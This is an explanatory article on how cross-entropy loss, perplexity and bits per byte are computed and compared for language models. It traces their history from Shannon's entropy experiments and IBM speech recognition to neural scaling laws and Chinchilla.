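# Cross-Entropy, Perplexity and Access to Token Probabilities in the Evaluation of Language Models

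## How cross-entropy and perplexity are computed from a model's output

Cross-entropy loss and perplexity measure how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a program that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. Both measures summarise how much probability the model gave to the pieces that actually came next, and lower values are better. Developers train models largely by reducing the loss, and researchers report loss or perplexity when they compare models, a practice that began in speech recognition in the 1970s. Computing either measure requires the model's probabilities. Anyone who has the model's weights can obtain these, but commercial providers may or may not return them.

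A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training is the later training that turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model. A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. An external evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests a model, often for dangerous capabilities.

Loss and perplexity apply most directly to base models, because these are trained only to predict text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, divide training into three stages. In the first, the model predicts enormous amounts of text, and in the second, it learns from examples of instructions with good responses. Both stages use cross-entropy loss. The third stage rewards the model for responses that people prefer, instead of training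 it to predict the next word of an existing text.

### From a prompt to token probabilities

Before the model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are units from a set vocabulary. The tokenizer is a separate program that the developer fixes before training. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, builds the vocabulary by merging sequences of bytes that often occur together, so common words tend to have their own tokens, while rare words tend to be split into several.

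Suppose the prompt is "She filled the". The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative, and do not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "kettle", "bath" and "glass", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by e, about 2.718. The logarithms of the three probabilities, called log-probabilities, are −0.408, −1.408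 and −2.408. The computation is the same for a real vocabulary, which has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

A program that generates text draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. Before drawing, it may divide all the logits by a number called the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more probability is concentrated on the most likely token, though the order of the candidates stays the same. At a temperature of 0.5 the three probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and at a temperature of 2 they become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, the top word has a probability of 0.95 at temperature 0.1, 0.44 at temperature 1 and 0.27 at temperature 10. Temperature is a setting for generating text, so evaluators normally compute loss at temperature 1, which leaves the distribution as the model learned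 it.

To score an existing text, the evaluator feeds all of it to the model and, without sampling any tokens, reads off the probability of the token that actually comes next at each position. Even where the model favoured a different token, the true token serves as context for the next prediction. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that one run of the model yields the logits for every position, which makes scoring a long text much faster than generating one.

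### Surprisal, loss and perplexity

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, −log p. It is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Surprisal is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2; one nat is about 1.443 bits.

Cross-entropy loss is the average surprisal over the N tokens of a text:

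L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The name "cross-entropy" comes from a more general formula for comparing two probability distributions, −Σ y(w) log q(w), where y is the correct distribution and q is the model's. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the correct distribution in training assigns 1 to the word that came next and 0 to every other word. All the other words' terms are therefore zero, and the sum equals the surprisal of the true next word.

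Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, it also equals the probability of the whole text raised to the power −1/N:

PPL = exp(L) = P(text)^(−1/N)

A short text shows the arithmetic. Suppose an evaluator supplies "The kettle was empty", and the model, starting from a marker that opens the text, gives its four tokens these invented probabilities:

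| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| kettle | 0.25 | 1.386 | 2.000 |
| was | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.322 |
| empty | 0.1 | 2.303 | 3.322 |
| Whole text | 0.01 | 4.605 | 6.644 |

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the four tokens in a sequence, their joint probability is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.01. The cross-entropy loss is −ln(0.01) / 4 = 4.605 / 4 = 1.151 nats per token, and the perplexity is exp(1.151) = 3.16. On average, the model's uncertainty at each step was equivalent to a choice among 3.16 equally likely tokens.

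That reading is exact when the options are equally likely. In an earlier chapter of their textbook, *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin imagine a language of three words, "red", "blue" and "green". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A second model gives "red" 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, and its perplexity on the text "red red red red blue" is 1.89, although three words are still possible at every step. The chapter also compares three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on 1.5 million further words. The model that used only word frequencies had a perplexity of 962. Using one previous word lowered the perplexity to 170, and using two lowered it to 109.

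A single token to which the model gives a very low probability can raise the average loss substantially. If the model had given "empty" a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.1, and the other three predictions had stayed the same, the perplexity of the kettle sentence would have risen from 3.16 to 17.8.

### Why perplexities from different tokenizers do not compare

Suppose a second model's tokenizer has no entry for "kettle" and splits the word into "ket" and "tle". The model gives each half a probability of 0.5. These multiply to 0.25, the probability the first model gave the whole word, so the text again has a joint probability of 0.01. The two models predicted the text equally well, but the second model's total surprisal is divided by five tokens rather than four.

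| | Four tokens | Five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probability | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total surprisal | 6.64 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Loss per token | 1.151 nats | 0.921 nats |
| Perplexity | 3.16 | 2.51 |
| Bits per byte | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The second model's perplexity is about 20 percent better only because its denominator is different. Jurafsky and Martin therefore recommend using perplexity only to compare models that share a tokenizer.

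Bits per byte, in the last row, divides the total surprisal by something that belongs to the text. The sentence has 20 characters, counting spaces, and each takes one byte of storage, so both models score 6.64 / 20 = 0.33. The general formula is:

bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × log₂(PPL)

*Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) bases the conversion on the observation that the amount of information in a test set, under a given model, is the same however the text is segmented. The conversion can also use word counts, and *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) defines perplexity per word for that purpose. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses bits per byte to compare models across tokenizations, and the evaluation software that Biderman and colleagues maintain reports bits per byte alongside perplexity per word and per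 byte.

The same text can usually be split into tokens in more than one way. A vocabulary that contains "kettle" will usually also contain "ket" and "tle", so the model assigns some probability to the two-token split, even though its tokenizer never produces it. The exact probability of a text is the sum over all possible splits. *Training a Tokenizer for Free* notes that this sum is infeasible to compute, so evaluators score only the split the tokenizer chose and accept a slight underestimate.

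Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, raise a larger objection to the common description of bits per byte as "tokenizer-agnostic". An untrained model gives every token in a vocabulary of size V roughly the same probability, 1/V. Each token then contributes log₂ V bits, so the score is log₂ V times the number of tokens per byte. A larger vocabulary raises the first factor and lowers the second, but the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the score is best at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Untrained models' scores differ by 0.88 bits per byte between two published tokenizers with 200,000 entries each, one of which can merge text across word boundaries.

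The head start arises because the tokenizer was itself trained on text. Common strings became single tokens, so even uniform guessing over tokens favours common text. If a tokenizer instead cuts text into blocks of fixed length, the effect disappears, and every untrained model scores exactly 8 bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no metric can simultaneously give the best score only to the true distribution, give equal scores to equal predictions, and make untrained models tie. Bits per byte fails only the last condition. It is still the right metric for comparing how many bits each pair of tokenizer and model needs to encode a text, but it does not isolate the model's contribution.

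### The floor under the loss

A loss of zero would require a probability of 1 for every token that occurs, and text is not that predictable. After "She filled the", several continuations are reasonable, and even perfect knowledge of the language would not determine which one a writer chose. Entropy measures this uncertainty. For a source that produces outcomes x with probabilities p(x), the entropy is H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), which is the average surprisal when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

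*N-gram Language Models* illustrates entropy with a race of eight horses. The first four have chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the other four have 1/64 each. The entropy is 2 bits. A model that gives every horse 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits whichever horse wins, so its cross-entropy is 3 bits. It pays one bit more than necessary because its probabilities are wrong. That excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the model from the source, and the relation holds for any source p and model q:

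−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the source's. A perfect model of the race would therefore still have a loss of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4. Because the divergence is never negative, researchers can also use a model's cross-entropy as an upper bound on an entropy they cannot observe. *Disambiguatory Signals are Stronger in Word-initial Positions* (2021) does this for the words of a language, using models that predict one character at a time.

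Nobody knows p for real text, so averaging surprisal over a sample estimates the left-hand side of the equation but not the separate terms on the right. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that one cannot tell how much of the loss on a single word was unavoidable without asking humans. Estimates of the unavoidable loss, or floor, come from fitting curves to the losses of many models. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) use a floor of about 0.317 nats per byte (0.46 bits per byte) for recent web text and allow for a range from 0.260 to 0.334 nats. This uncertainty matters most for the best models, whose losses are closest to the floor.

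Percentage changes in loss are hard to interpret for the same reason. If the floor is 0.46 bits per byte and a model improves from 0.66 to 0.56, its loss falls by 15 percent, but the part that better prediction could remove falls by half. The floor also depends on the source of the data, so an estimate for web pages does not apply to computer code or chess games.

### What moves a reported score

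The formula for the loss conditions each token on all the tokens before it, but a model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, its context window. The quickest way to score a longer text is to cut it into separate pieces that each fit in the window. Biderman and colleagues give the example of a 4,500-token document and a model with a 2,048-token window. The document is cut into three pieces, and the model predicts the first tokens of each piece with almost no context. This raises the measured loss, an effect *Shortformer* (2020) calls the early token curse. The effect is largest for models with short windows, because the text has to be cut into more pieces.

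Overlapping windows reduce the penalty. The evaluator moves the window forward by less than its full length and scores only the new tokens, so that each has plenty of preceding context. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide to its software library, measures the effect on GPT-2 Large, a model OpenAI released in 2019, with a window of 1,024 tokens. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the perplexity is 19.44 with separate windows and 16.44 when the window moves 512 tokens at a time.

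A difference of that size can be mistaken for an improvement in the model. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced a way of encoding token positions that lets a model read inputs longer than those it trained on, and perplexity fell on longer inputs. The paper's analysis attributed most of the gain to fewer tokens being predicted with little preceding context, a problem known as the early token curse.

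Overlapping windows take more computing time, up to twice as much when the window moves by half its length and over a thousand times as much for GPT-2 when it moves by one token. Biderman and colleagues' software uses non-overlapping windows as a compromise between computing time and accuracy. More context also does not always make a score more representative. *Adding Recurrence to Pretrained Transformers for Improved Efficiency and Context Size* (2020) argues that GPT-2's score on a 1,024th token, given the previous 1,023, may not indicate how well the model writes from a short prompt. Two scores are comparable only if they follow the same windowing convention.

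The test text also has to be new to the model. *N-gram Language Models* warns that test sentences in the training data receive artificially high probabilities and make perplexity badly inaccurate. A memorised passage can have a loss near zero, far below the entropy of its source, which is a lower bound only for new text. Models now train on much of the public web, so new text is not easy to find. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took theirs from a web crawl in August 2026, after most of the models they compared had finished training.

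A model's average also depends on the mixture of text in the corpus. The validation set in *Byte Language Models*, for example, has 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, academic papers, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia articles. Even differences between single sources can mislead. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that reports perplexity separately for many kinds of text, includes three collections from fringe online communities. Perplexity was high on short posts from the social network Gab and low on long joined-up threads from 4chan and "manosphere" forums. The paper attributes the gap mainly to length, since a long thread supplies context that a short post does not, so the gap doesn't show that the models knew one kind of toxic language better than another.

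### The loss on a text and the probability of an answer

An evaluator often wants to know about one answer and not about a whole text. The probability of an answer given a question uses the same log-probabilities but adds up fewer of them:

log P(answer | question) = Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | question, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

Biderman and colleagues describe a procedure that joins the question and answer, runs the model once, discards the predictions for the question and sums the log-probabilities of the answer tokens. For the question "Who wrote the book *The Origin of Species*?", the sum covers "Charles" given the question, then "Darwin" given the question and "Charles". The loss on the full string would also depend on how well the model predicts the wording of the question, which has no bearing on whether it can name the author.

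In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator sums the log-probabilities of each option's tokens and takes the option with the highest sum as the model's answer. This puts long options at a disadvantage, because each additional token can only lower the sum. Evaluators may divide the sum by the number of tokens or bytes, or subtract the log-probability that the option has without the question. The question's format also affects the results. Biderman and colleagues tested several models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, first scoring the text of each answer and then listing the answers in the prompt and scoring only their letters. Scoring letters instead of text raised Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy from 56.7 to 81.3 percent and lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0 to 26.6 percent.

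A model can also become much less likely to answer a question correctly while its average loss on the text barely changes. If the probability of the one token that holds the answer drops from 0.5 to 0.05 in a document of 5,000 tokens, the average loss rises by less than 0.0005 nats, which is too little to notice. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) reviews evidence of this kind from long documents and adds that a confident model can have lower perplexity than a less confident model that makes fewer errors. Suppose two models each make ten choices between two tokens. The first gives the right token a probability of 0.55 every time, so it gets all ten right and has a perplexity of 1.82. The second gives the right token 0.99 nine times and 0.01 once, so it gets nine right but has a perplexity of 1.60.

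Schaeffer and Koyejo split the surprisal of a correct multiple-choice answer into three parts, which come from responding with any of the listed options, choosing the right one among them, and wording it exactly. Only the second part affects accuracy. For an untrained model with a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens, the correct answers in MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge, had an average surprisal of about 135 bits, of which 95.5 came from producing a listed option and 40 from choosing the right one. Enlarging the vocabulary to about a million tokens added 27.8 bits to the surprisal of the same answers, while accuracy stayed at chance.

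## Perplexity from Shannon to speech recognition, 1948 to 2000

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, defined the entropy of a source of messages in 1948. For printed English, it is the average number of binary digits per letter that the most efficient code would need. Entropy is hard to calculate because each letter depends on the letters before it, sometimes at long range. Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, began with frequency tables. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.70 bits. Using letter frequencies lowers the figure to 4.14 bits, using the frequencies of pairs lowers it to 3.56, and using those of triples lowers it to about 3.3. Shannon had no tables for longer sequences, so he turned to people, who implicitly know a great deal about the statistics of their language.

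### Shannon's guessing experiment

In the simplest version, a subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, with the space as a 27th letter. After a wrong guess, the experimenter supplied the right letter and the subject moved on. The subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, or 69 percent. Most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

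In a second version, the subject kept guessing each letter until it was right, and the experimenter recorded the number of guesses. One passage began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". The subject needed 15 guesses for the R of "reverse" but only one for the E after it. Of 102 letters and spaces, the subject got 79 on the first guess and 8 on the second, and only 8 took more than five guesses.

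The list of guess counts contains the same information as the passage. Shannon imagined an identical twin who always guesses as the subject does. Someone with only the counts could recover every letter by having the twin make the listed number of guesses at each position. The text and the counts therefore have the same entropy, but the counts are much simpler to analyse because most of them are 1.

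The bounds assume an ideal predictor, who guesses letters in order of decreasing probability. If qᵢ is the share of letters that this predictor finds on guess number i, the entropy F of the next letter lies between two sums:

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The upper bound treats each count as independent of its context. Any pattern in the counts would make them more predictable and could only lower the entropy. The lower bound is the entropy of the most predictable language that would produce the same shares. In such a language, each context allows a certain number of equally likely letters and no others.

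Shannon illustrates this with a case where the first guess is right 60 percent of the time, the second 20 percent, the third and fourth 5 percent each, and the fifth to eighth 2.5 percent each. The upper bound is 1.87 bits. The same shares would arise if the next letter were certain 40 percent of the time, a choice between two letters 30 percent of the time, among four 10 percent, and among eight 20 percent. These cases carry 0, 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the lower bound is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.1 bits.

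For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 samples of 15 letters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and ran a similar test in which the subject knew the preceding 100 letters. Some of the results were:

| Letters already known | First guess right (%) | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2 | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 29.2 | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 51 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 67 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
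| 14 | 60 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The first two rows come from frequency tables and the others from human guesses. Shannon concluded that the entropy of ordinary literary English is around one bit per letter when long-range effects are included.

The figures are noisy because there were so few samples. The upper bound was 2.2 bits with five known letters and 2.8 with six, although Shannon had proved that more context can never raise the true bound. The lower bound also assumes an ideal predictor, which people are not. Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the bound was loose enough to compensate for this.

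A language model can replace the human guesser in Shannon's game, without the need for repeated guesses. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) tested four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters this way. On web text, their average surprisal per character fell within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context. Shannon had thought the entropy was levelling off at about that point, but the models' surprisal kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters. On poetry, the surprisal was higher and seemed to level off.

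### Perplexity as the difficulty of a task

IBM began research on speech recognition in 1972, and the information theorist Fred Jelinek soon took over the group. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, describes how it turned recognition into a problem of probabilities. Given an acoustic signal A, the recogniser searches for the string of words W that maximises

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that these words would produce this sound, and the second is the probability that the speaker would say them. The group named the two components the acoustic model and the language model, and coined the word "perplexity".

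The group's first task was to recognise sentences from an artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Such a grammar permits only certain words at each point, so a large vocabulary does not necessarily make the task hard. Teams in a parallel programme under ARPA, the US defence research agency, measured difficulty by the branching factor, the average number of words that could come next. Jelinek calls this a "false measure". Suppose a grammar alternates between positions that permit one word and positions that permit 99 equally likely words. Its branching factor is 50, but its entropy per word is half of log₂ 99, which gives a perplexity of √99, or about 10.

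Jelinek, Mercer and colleagues (1977), in *Perplexity—A Measure of the Difficulty of Speech Recognition Tasks*, argued from counterexamples that neither vocabulary size nor branching factor was adequate. They compared three existing tasks:

| Task | Vocabulary | Dynamic branching factor | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM-Lasers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 |
| IBM-Raleigh | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 |
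| CMU-AIX05 | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 |

CMU-AIX05 had four times the vocabulary of IBM-Raleigh and nearly five times its branching factor, yet its perplexity was lower. Jelinek and colleagues acknowledged that perplexity had weaknesses too. Jelinek mentions in his later account that it does not account for how similar words sound. A choice between two equally likely words has a perplexity of 2 whether the words are "bath" and "path" or "bath" and "kettle".

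For an artificial grammar, the probabilities follow from the grammar, so perplexity described the task alone. That changed around 1978, when the IBM group moved to sentences from the company's correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Nobody knew the true probabilities of such sentences, so the group estimated them from trigrams (sequences of three words) by counting how often each word followed a given pair.

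Many perfectly good trigrams never occur in the training text. Rosenfeld (2000), in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, reports that after 38 million words of newspaper articles, a third of the trigrams in new articles from the same source were still new. A model that gave them a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity, and the recogniser could never output the right words, however clearly the speaker pronounced them. The IBM group therefore mixed the trigram frequencies f with those of pairs and single words:

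P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

The weights λ are non-negative and add up to 1. When an estimated model replaced a known grammar, perplexity depended on both the text and the model. Researchers could compare models by measuring their perplexity on the same text, and this became the measure's main use.

### A bound from 583 million words

A later IBM team returned to Shannon's question with a trigram model. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) trained the model on 583 million words from news agencies, encyclopedias, the Canadian parliament, office correspondence and other sources. They tested it on the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of 500 prose samples first printed in 1961, which contains about a million words and 5.96 million characters. The model had to predict all 95 printable characters,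 including capitals and punctuation.

The model's cross-entropy was 1.75 bits per character, which is an upper bound on the entropy of English to the extent that the corpus represents English. Predicting the words accounted for 1.61 bits, and the spelling of unknown words, capitals and spacing accounted for the rest. The figure also measures compression. The corpus takes 8 bits per character in ordinary storage, 4.43 after the standard Unix compression program, and 1.75 with the model.

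The bound is looser than Shannon's 1.3 bits, although the two figures use different alphabets. Brown and colleagues thought that people probably predicted English better than their model, and called its reliance on three-word sequences "almost moronic". But estimates from human subjects rested on a few hundred letters at most, so the model's estimate was statistically more reliable. They warned that even restricting the model's alphabet to characters that occur in the test text would lower the score and invalidate the bound.

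They proposed the Brown Corpus as a common test for language models. Models would be scored by character, so competing groups would not have to agree on a vocabulary. They also wrote that in speech recognition, machine translation and several other tasks, models with lower cross-entropy "lead directly to better performance". Speech researchers could test this claim because they had a separate measure of success.

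### Lower perplexity without fewer errors

That measure is the word error rate, the number of words a recogniser gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Perplexity tracks the word error rate well when language models differ greatly in quality. *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, an article on the linguistics blog Language Log, compares four language models in the same recogniser. Models with perplexities of 58, 110, 742 and 4,987 gave error rates of 5.1, 7.4, 32.8 and 69.2 percent respectively.

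Improvements to an already good model brought smaller gains. In his doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Statistical Language Modeling*, Rosenfeld added information from earlier in the document to a trigram model, so that one word could raise the probability of related words much later. Perplexity fell by 32 to 39 percent, but recognition errors fell by only 10 to 14 percent.

Some models with lower perplexity made more errors. In *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, Clarkson and Robinson (1999) reported this for mixture models, which combine several smaller models for different topics or styles. To find out why, they reduced one mixture model's training data to 42 percent of its original size, which brought its perplexity to 134.4, the same as that of an ordinary trigram model. On recordings of broadcast news, the mixture model had a higher word error rate than the trigram model,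 39.3 percent compared with 37.9 percent.

They then counted how often each model gave the correct words a high, medium or low probability. The two distributions were almost identical, so the difference in errors had to come from how the models divided the remaining probability among the wrong words, which does not affect perplexity.

A recogniser does not need the right word to be probable in absolute terms. The word only has to beat the alternatives that fit the sound. Suppose a speaker says "bath", and the acoustic model finds "bath" and "path" equally good matches. These invented language models would then give different results:

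| | P("bath") | P("path") | Surprisal of "bath" | Recogniser's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 3.32 bits | bath |
| Model B | 0.12 | 0.20 | 3.06 bits | path |

Model B has the lower surprisal, and therefore the better perplexity, but causes the error. Conversely, a model that raises the probability of "bath" from 0.10 to 0.50 when no other word fits the sound improves its perplexity without correcting any errors. *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2006) likewise explains that perplexity measures how well a model predicts the correct text, while a recogniser has to discriminate between the candidates from its acoustic model.

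How often this matters depends on which models researchers compare. Clarkson and Robinson built 50 models of several types, with varying amounts of training data, and found a correlation of 0.955 between perplexity and word error rate. That is high, but a developer usually wants to know which of two similar models is better. Kendall's rank correlation in the same experiment was 0.840. If no models tied, perplexity and word error rate ranked about 98 of the 1,225 pairs, or 8 percent, in opposite orders.

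Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf (1999), in *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation*, found a much weaker relationship. They observed that perplexity works well for simple models based on short word sequences but poorly for more complicated ones. In one of their comparisons, its correlation with word accuracy was only −0.36. Their alternative metric, which uses the difference between the score of the correct word and that of the word the model scored highest in the same context, had a correlation of 0.82. On Switchboard, a collection of conversational speech, the strength of the correlation was 0.59 for perplexity and 0.81 for the new metric.

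Clarkson and Robinson tried several replacements for perplexity. Ranking the correct word against the rest of the vocabulary worked about as well. Their best measure weighted the log-probability of the correct word by 0.9 and the negative entropy of the model's whole distribution by 0.1, which favours models that concentrate their probability on fewer words. This raised Kendall's coefficient from 0.840 to 0.868. When they used the measure to set the weights inside mixture models, word error rates fell by a small but statistically significant 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. None of these measures accounts for which words sound alike, so they address only part of the problem.

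Perplexity remained in use because researchers could compute it from text alone, without running a recogniser, and no alternative was clearly better. Rosenfeld judged that attempts to replace it had met with limited success. His survey gives the rule of thumb that a 5 percent reduction in perplexity usually has no practical significance, while one of 10 to 20 percent usually brings some improvement in the application. A reduction of 30 percent or more over a good baseline is significant and rare. Whatever the starting perplexity, a 5 percent reduction lowers the loss by about 0.05 nats per word, and a 30 percent reduction lowers it by about 0.36 nats.

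Rosenfeld also thought the models then in use were close to their limit. An informal estimate from IBM suggested that trigram models would stop improving after a few billion words of training text, an amount researchers already had in several fields. People could still easily beat the models at predicting text. Rosenfeld expected further progress to come from building knowledge of language into the models, since more text alone was unlikely to improve them much.

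## Scaling laws make loss the standard measure of progress, from 2018

Rosenfeld's doubts about training on more text made sense for trigram models, which depend on counts of exact word sequences. Neural networks learn more general patterns, and their predictions kept improving as researchers enlarged them and gave them more text. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most later language models. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI trained GPT-2 simply to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Most of the results in the announcement are perplexities or bits per character.

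Researchers had usually trained and tested a model on different parts of the same corpus. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, tested GPT-2 and three smaller versions on eight datasets without training them on any of the eight. GPT-2 set records on seven. Some of the perplexities were:

| Test corpus | Previous record | 117 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
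|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 99.8 | 35.13 | 8.63 |
| Penn Treebank | 46.54 | 65.85 | 35.76 |
| WikiText-103 | 18.3 | 37.50 | 17.48 |
| One Billion Word | 21.8 | 75.20 | 42.16 |

LAMBADA consists of passages whose last word people can guess only with at least 50 tokens of context. One Billion Word was the only benchmark on which GPT-2 did not set a record. Its sentences are shuffled, so earlier sentences don't help predict later ones. Undoing the corpora's unusual spacing and punctuation lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, more than its lead on WikiText-103.

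Radford and colleagues also gave a reason to care about prediction itself. Ordinary web pages contain demonstrations of many tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation. A model that predicts the English words well has, in effect, translated the French. The loss on those words is part of the loss on the whole text, so a model with the lowest possible loss overall would also have the lowest possible loss on the translation. It was unclear whether training could get close to that point in practice. All four models were still improving with further training.

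### Power laws in the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how fast the loss falls. Working mainly at OpenAI, they trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found three power laws, each of which holds when nothing else limits the model:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

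L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the amount of computation used in training (compute), assuming the developer divides it optimally between model size and data. The unit of C is a petaflop/s-day, about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and doubling the compute multiplies it by 0.97.

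These exponents are small, so halving the loss through compute alone would take about a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.050)). But halving the loss is a large improvement. For example, a fall from 3 nats to 1.5 nats lowers the perplexity from 20 to 4.5.

The trends held over six orders of magnitude in model size and eight in compute. The shape of the network made little difference by comparison. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss on books and Wikipedia fell along with loss on the training corpus, and the gap between them stayed roughly constant. A developer could therefore measure loss on one kind of text and expect similar progress on others.

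Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that the large constants in the formulas depend on the tokenizer and have no fundamental meaning. The formulas also have no floor, so they predict that loss approaches zero as models grow. The paper acknowledges that the curves must level off before reaching zero, although the researchers saw no leveling off in their measurements.

The scaling laws also informed how developers divided compute between model size and data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model therefore has to train on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. For ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as many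 tokens. Developers largely followed this approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were too large for the amount of data they had seen. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that size and data should grow at about the same rate. They attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually, and a run does best when this schedule ends with the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all models, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. Many of their models were also very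 small, and the relationship between compute and the best model size bends slightly as models grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the final loss as a sum of three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

E is the loss of an ideal predictor and should correspond to the entropy of the text. The second term is the extra loss that even a perfectly trained model has because it is limited to N parameters. The third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens for a limited number of steps. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

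To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model, N^0.34 is about 4,870 and D^0.28 is about 2,520, which gives:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / 4,870 + 410.7 / 2,520 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 nats per token

The floor accounts for 87 percent of the total loss. Enlarging the model without limit could reduce the loss by only 0.083 nats, while more data could reduce it by twice as much.

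The formula gives 1.99 nats for Gopher, which used nearly the same compute. The predicted difference of about 0.05 nats means a perplexity about 5 percent lower for Chinchilla, an improvement too small to matter in practice by Rosenfeld's rule of thumb. Yet Chinchilla answered 67.5 percent of MMLU questions correctly, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher. The predicted improvement in loss is much larger as a share of the loss above the floor.

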